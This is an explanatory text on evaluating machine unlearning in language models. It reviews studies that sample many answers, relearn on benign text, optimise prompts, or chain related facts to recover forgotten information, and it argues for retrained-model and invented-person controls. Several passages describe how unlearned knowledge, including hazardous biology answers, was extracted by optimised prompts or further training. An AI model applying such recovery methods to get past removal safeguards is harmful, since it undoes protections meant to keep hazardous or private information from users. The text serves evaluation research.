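| Harder test | How it helps a model that never had the fact | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling many answers | More chances to guess | The reference model or invented people, with the same number of samples and the same settings |
| Training the model further | The model learns the question format and what the people have in common | The reference model after the same training, or questions about invented people after that training |
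| Adding an optimised prompt | The prompt can carry information about the answers | The reference model with the same prompt |
| Collecting related facts | Each fact is another clue | Invented people with the same related facts |

### Sampling many answers

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Most unlearning benchmarks instead always take the most likely token. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this hides leaks that users would see.

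Their measure scores each of *k* sampled answers from 0 to 1 for how fully it reveals the fact, keeps the highest score, and averages over the questions. When an answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, Leak@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the *k* answers reveals it. To estimate this, the researchers sample 200 answers per question. If *c* of them reveal the fact, then for that question

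Leak@k = 1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*) / C(200, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* answers misses every leak. If 6 of the 200 answers reveal the fact, Leak@1 is 3% and Leak@10 is 27%.

The researchers used three benchmarks: TOFU, MUSE-News (questions about BBC articles) and the biology part of WMDP (questions about hazardous knowledge). The table gives results for a small Llama model made to forget 20 of TOFU's fictional authors, with no limit on which tokens it could sample.

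| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retention loss | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Leakage rises sharply with the number of samples, and Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from this that current methods achieve only limited forgetting. But leakage also rises sharply for the retrained model, which outputs 62% of the facts in 128 attempts although it was never trained on text about the authors. NPO's 74.5% is therefore only 12 points above this control, and BLUR-NPO is 7 points below it. RULE, which repeatedly trains the model against its own leaking answers, is 58 points below the control.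 Such low leakage is a good result for exposure, but as a measure of removal it suggests heavy over-suppression.

Comparing the models at one value of *k* isn't enough. LoUK, for example, nearly matches the retrained model with 128 samples but reveals the facts less than a third as often in a single answer.

Controls are harder to find for the other two benchmarks. The researchers plot a retrained model for MUSE-News but leave it out of the table that ranks the methods, and one of their examples suggests it should be included. When asked which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts. A number close to 666 is a natural guess. For WMDP they had no retrained model, and random guessing among its four options would produce the right answer at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

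The control can also confirm a leak. One TOFU question says an author was born in Tel Aviv on a given date and asks for the author's name, Moshe Ben-David. The retrained model's most revealing answer out of 128 was "Amos Golan", a plausible Israeli name. The NPO model gave the same wrong name when sampling only from the most likely tokens, but produced "Moshe Ben-David" when sampling from all of them. Since the retrained model never gave the correct name with the same settings, this looks like retained knowledge.

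#### How many samples to take

If one answer is right with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent answers is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance that one answer is right | At least once in 10 | At least once in 128 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.27% (a random birthday) | 2.7% | 30% |
| 10% (French for Ceccaldi, from his name) | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

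Suppose a name justifies a probability of 30% and the unlearned model gives 50%, an excess of 0.74 bits for a single answer. With ten samples, the chances of at least one correct answer are 97.2% and 99.9%, and the excess shrinks to 0.04 bits. With 128 samples, information about even a counter-typical person such as Ceccaldi will almost certainly appear to have leaked.

Taking more samples helps when facts are hard to guess. Suppose a model still gives the right birthday a probability of 5%. An evaluator who asks 100 questions and takes ten samples for each can expect the right birthday to appear at least once for about 40 questions, compared with about 3 for the control. With one sample each, the numbers would be 5 and fewer than 1.

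A reasonable rule is to choose *k* so that the control succeeds on no more than half of the questions. That allows about 250 samples for a birthday, 6 for Ceccaldi's language and only 1 for a guess with a 30% probability. Counting the correct answers is usually better still. With 200 samples, rates of 30% and 50% give about 60 and 100 correct answers, which are easy to tell apart.

### Training the model further

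Unlearning may hide a fact without removing it. To check, researchers train the unlearned model a little more on text that does not contain the answer, then ask the question again.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared an original model, its unlearned version, and the unlearned version after further training that they call benign relearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten TOFU authors. They then picked one book title per author and trained the unlearned model on questions and answers about the authors that did not mention those titles. When asked to complete a list of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's best-known books, the original model gave "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", and the relearned model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again.

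In a second experiment, a model produced Hermione's name again after relearning on excerpts from the Harry Potter books that had no sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger". In both experiments, relearning brought back the missing words in over 70% of cases if the unlearning was light. It worked less well after more unlearning and, on TOFU, when it ran for more than 40 steps.

The relearning text must not contain the answer, because the model could then learn it again. Hu and colleagues point out that an earlier study used the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of its test questions. Their own results are convincing because the answers are hard to guess. A model that had never read about Al-Kuwaiti, for example, would be very unlikely to produce that title. If the question had been which country he comes from, the answer "Kuwait" would have been almost no evidence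 of retained knowledge, because a model could guess it from his name.

#### The random-birthday study

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a stricter idea of removal. If the answer to a question had been different, the parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different. With *Y* for the answer, θ for the original parameters and *U*(θ) for the parameters after unlearning, they require

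*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They apply this only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

The underlying idea also applies to guesses from names. If Jean Morel's biography had said that he spoke Italian, a model that had completely forgotten the biography should still guess French from his name. An evaluator could train two models on biographies that differ only in his language, make both forget him and compare their answers. Deeb and Roger did not run this test.

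They made a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters forget a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest, using questions with four options. They then calculated

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods when unlearning did little damage to other abilities. This is strong evidence that most of the information was still in the models. The wrong options were plausible. For the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain, for example, they were 1971, 1973 and 1978.

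The researchers also generated random names and birth years and fine-tuned the model on them. RMU, the method that scrambles internal values, again had a high recovery rate. The rate was below 35% for gradient ascent with a retention loss and for training on wrong answers.

These random birthdays allowed a proper control, a copy of the model that had never seen them. After the same retraining, this copy got at most 31.2% right. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but the margin of error was up to 5.5 points, and the researchers took the highest accuracy from several training settings.

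The control changes what a recovery rate means. If the original model gets 98% right, as it did in a related experiment, the ignorant copy has a recovery rate of 32%. A fairer measure subtracts the control's accuracy from both numbers:

(unlearned − control) / (original − control).

On this scale, a recovery rate of 35% becomes about 5%. Two of the methods therefore left almost nothing that retraining could recover.

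Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining could recover facts that were certainly still in the model. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then changed only the second half during unlearning. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They still warn that failing to recover facts does not prove they were removed, since an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model.

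An earlier version of the study found that retraining recovered the birthdays, but a few names in that version appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer's question led the researchers to find and replace the duplicates, retraining could no longer recover most of the information for two of the methods. When a test concerns names, an evaluator should check for duplicates, and probably also for rare surnames that appear in both the retraining text and the test.

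### When the test supplies the answer

Unlike random birthdays, most biographical facts have something in common, which can cause problems in testing. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors. The model's accuracy on questions about other TOFU authors rose significantly, although it had never been trained on information about them.

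Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the benchmark. Names may be one of them, because GPT-4 chose the authors' names to suit their birthplaces, but the study did not test this. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who retrains an unlearned model on some TOFU authors and sees facts about others return can't tell whether the model had kept those facts unless the reference model goes through the same retraining.

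A prompt can add information too. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, a program searched for a text of 100 tokens to place before each question. With it, a model that had unlearned hazardous biology answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that these correct answers amount to

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits,

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. The prompt therefore had room for the answers. That doesn't mean it contained them, since the program used fewer than ten questions to find it, and a quarter of the answers would have been right by chance.

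To test the idea, the researchers trained a small Llama model on the questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on that model. When they gave the prompt to a copy that had not been trained on the questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried answers to the second model, or it may just have helped that model use what it already knew. A prompt optimised on a model that had not memorised the questions would have helped separate these explanations.

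The question format also mattered. With the prompt that Łucki and colleagues' program found, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The control should therefore use the same format. Feng and colleagues also recommend limiting how much information a test may add and reporting the limit.

Added information doesn't explain every recovery. In another test by Łucki and colleagues, training an unlearned model on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning. Five examples are very unlikely to have taught it the answers to hundreds of other questions.

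### Inferring a fact from related facts

Users can also infer a removed fact from facts the model retains. Suppose a developer removes Ceccaldi's nationality, but the model retains the facts that he was born in a French town and worked for a French theatre company. A user who asks about his birthplace and work can infer that he was French.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such inferences matter in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* For each of two models, they chose 200 facts that the model had learned from YAGO3-10, a large collection of facts drawn mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and looked for chains of up to three facts that led to the forgotten one. For example, the facts that Emad Hamdy was born in Sohag Governorate and that Sohag Governorate is located in Sohag together implied that he was born in Sohag.

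Another language model rated how strongly the chains supported each fact, from 0 to 5. The researchers defined effectiveness as the average percentage by which unlearning lowered this rating. In most cases, effectiveness was at least 20% lower than when they tested only the fact, and in more than half of the cases it was over 30% lower.

This kind of inference relies on a fact about one person, such as an employer or birthplace, rather than on the name. Ceccaldi's name and French employer suggest different countries. For Jean Marais, the name and a French employer would both suggest France, so the answer "French" would not show which one the model had used.

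Whether an inference counts against the unlearning method depends on the forget set. If the developer had to remove only Ceccaldi's nationality, a reference model would still have learned his employer and would make the same inference. If the developer had to remove everything about him, naming his employer is already a leak. Wei, Niu and colleagues compare each unlearned model with the original rather than a retrained one, so their results measure exposure more than failed removal.

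Some of their chains may also contain guesses. A related fact counts if "yes" is the model's most likely answer and the entropy over "yes", "no" and "unknown" is at most 1 bit, so the probability of "yes" can be as low as 50%. A model that has never read about Jean Morel might still say "yes" with a probability of 80% when asked whether he was born in France. If the remaining 20% is split evenly, the entropy is 0.92 bits, so this guess from his name would count as a supporting fact. The chains also include errors, such as one that places Mecklenburg County inside the town of Pineville.

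Invented people can help tell these cases apart. The table gives made-up probabilities for the answer "French" after a developer has tried to remove everything about Ceccaldi.

| Question | Invented people with similar names | Ceccaldi |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives only the name | 10% | 10% |
| Gives the name and states a French employer | 90% | 90% |
| Gives only the name and asks for the employer first | 10% | 70% |

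The first two rows show no sign of retained knowledge, even though the second has a 90% chance of producing the right answer. In the third, the model has to supply the employer itself. For a stranger it can only make one up, but for Ceccaldi the probability of "French" rises to 70%, an excess of 2.8 bits. The model has probably retained the name of his employer, or something else that points to France, even though it no longer gives his nationality when asked directly.
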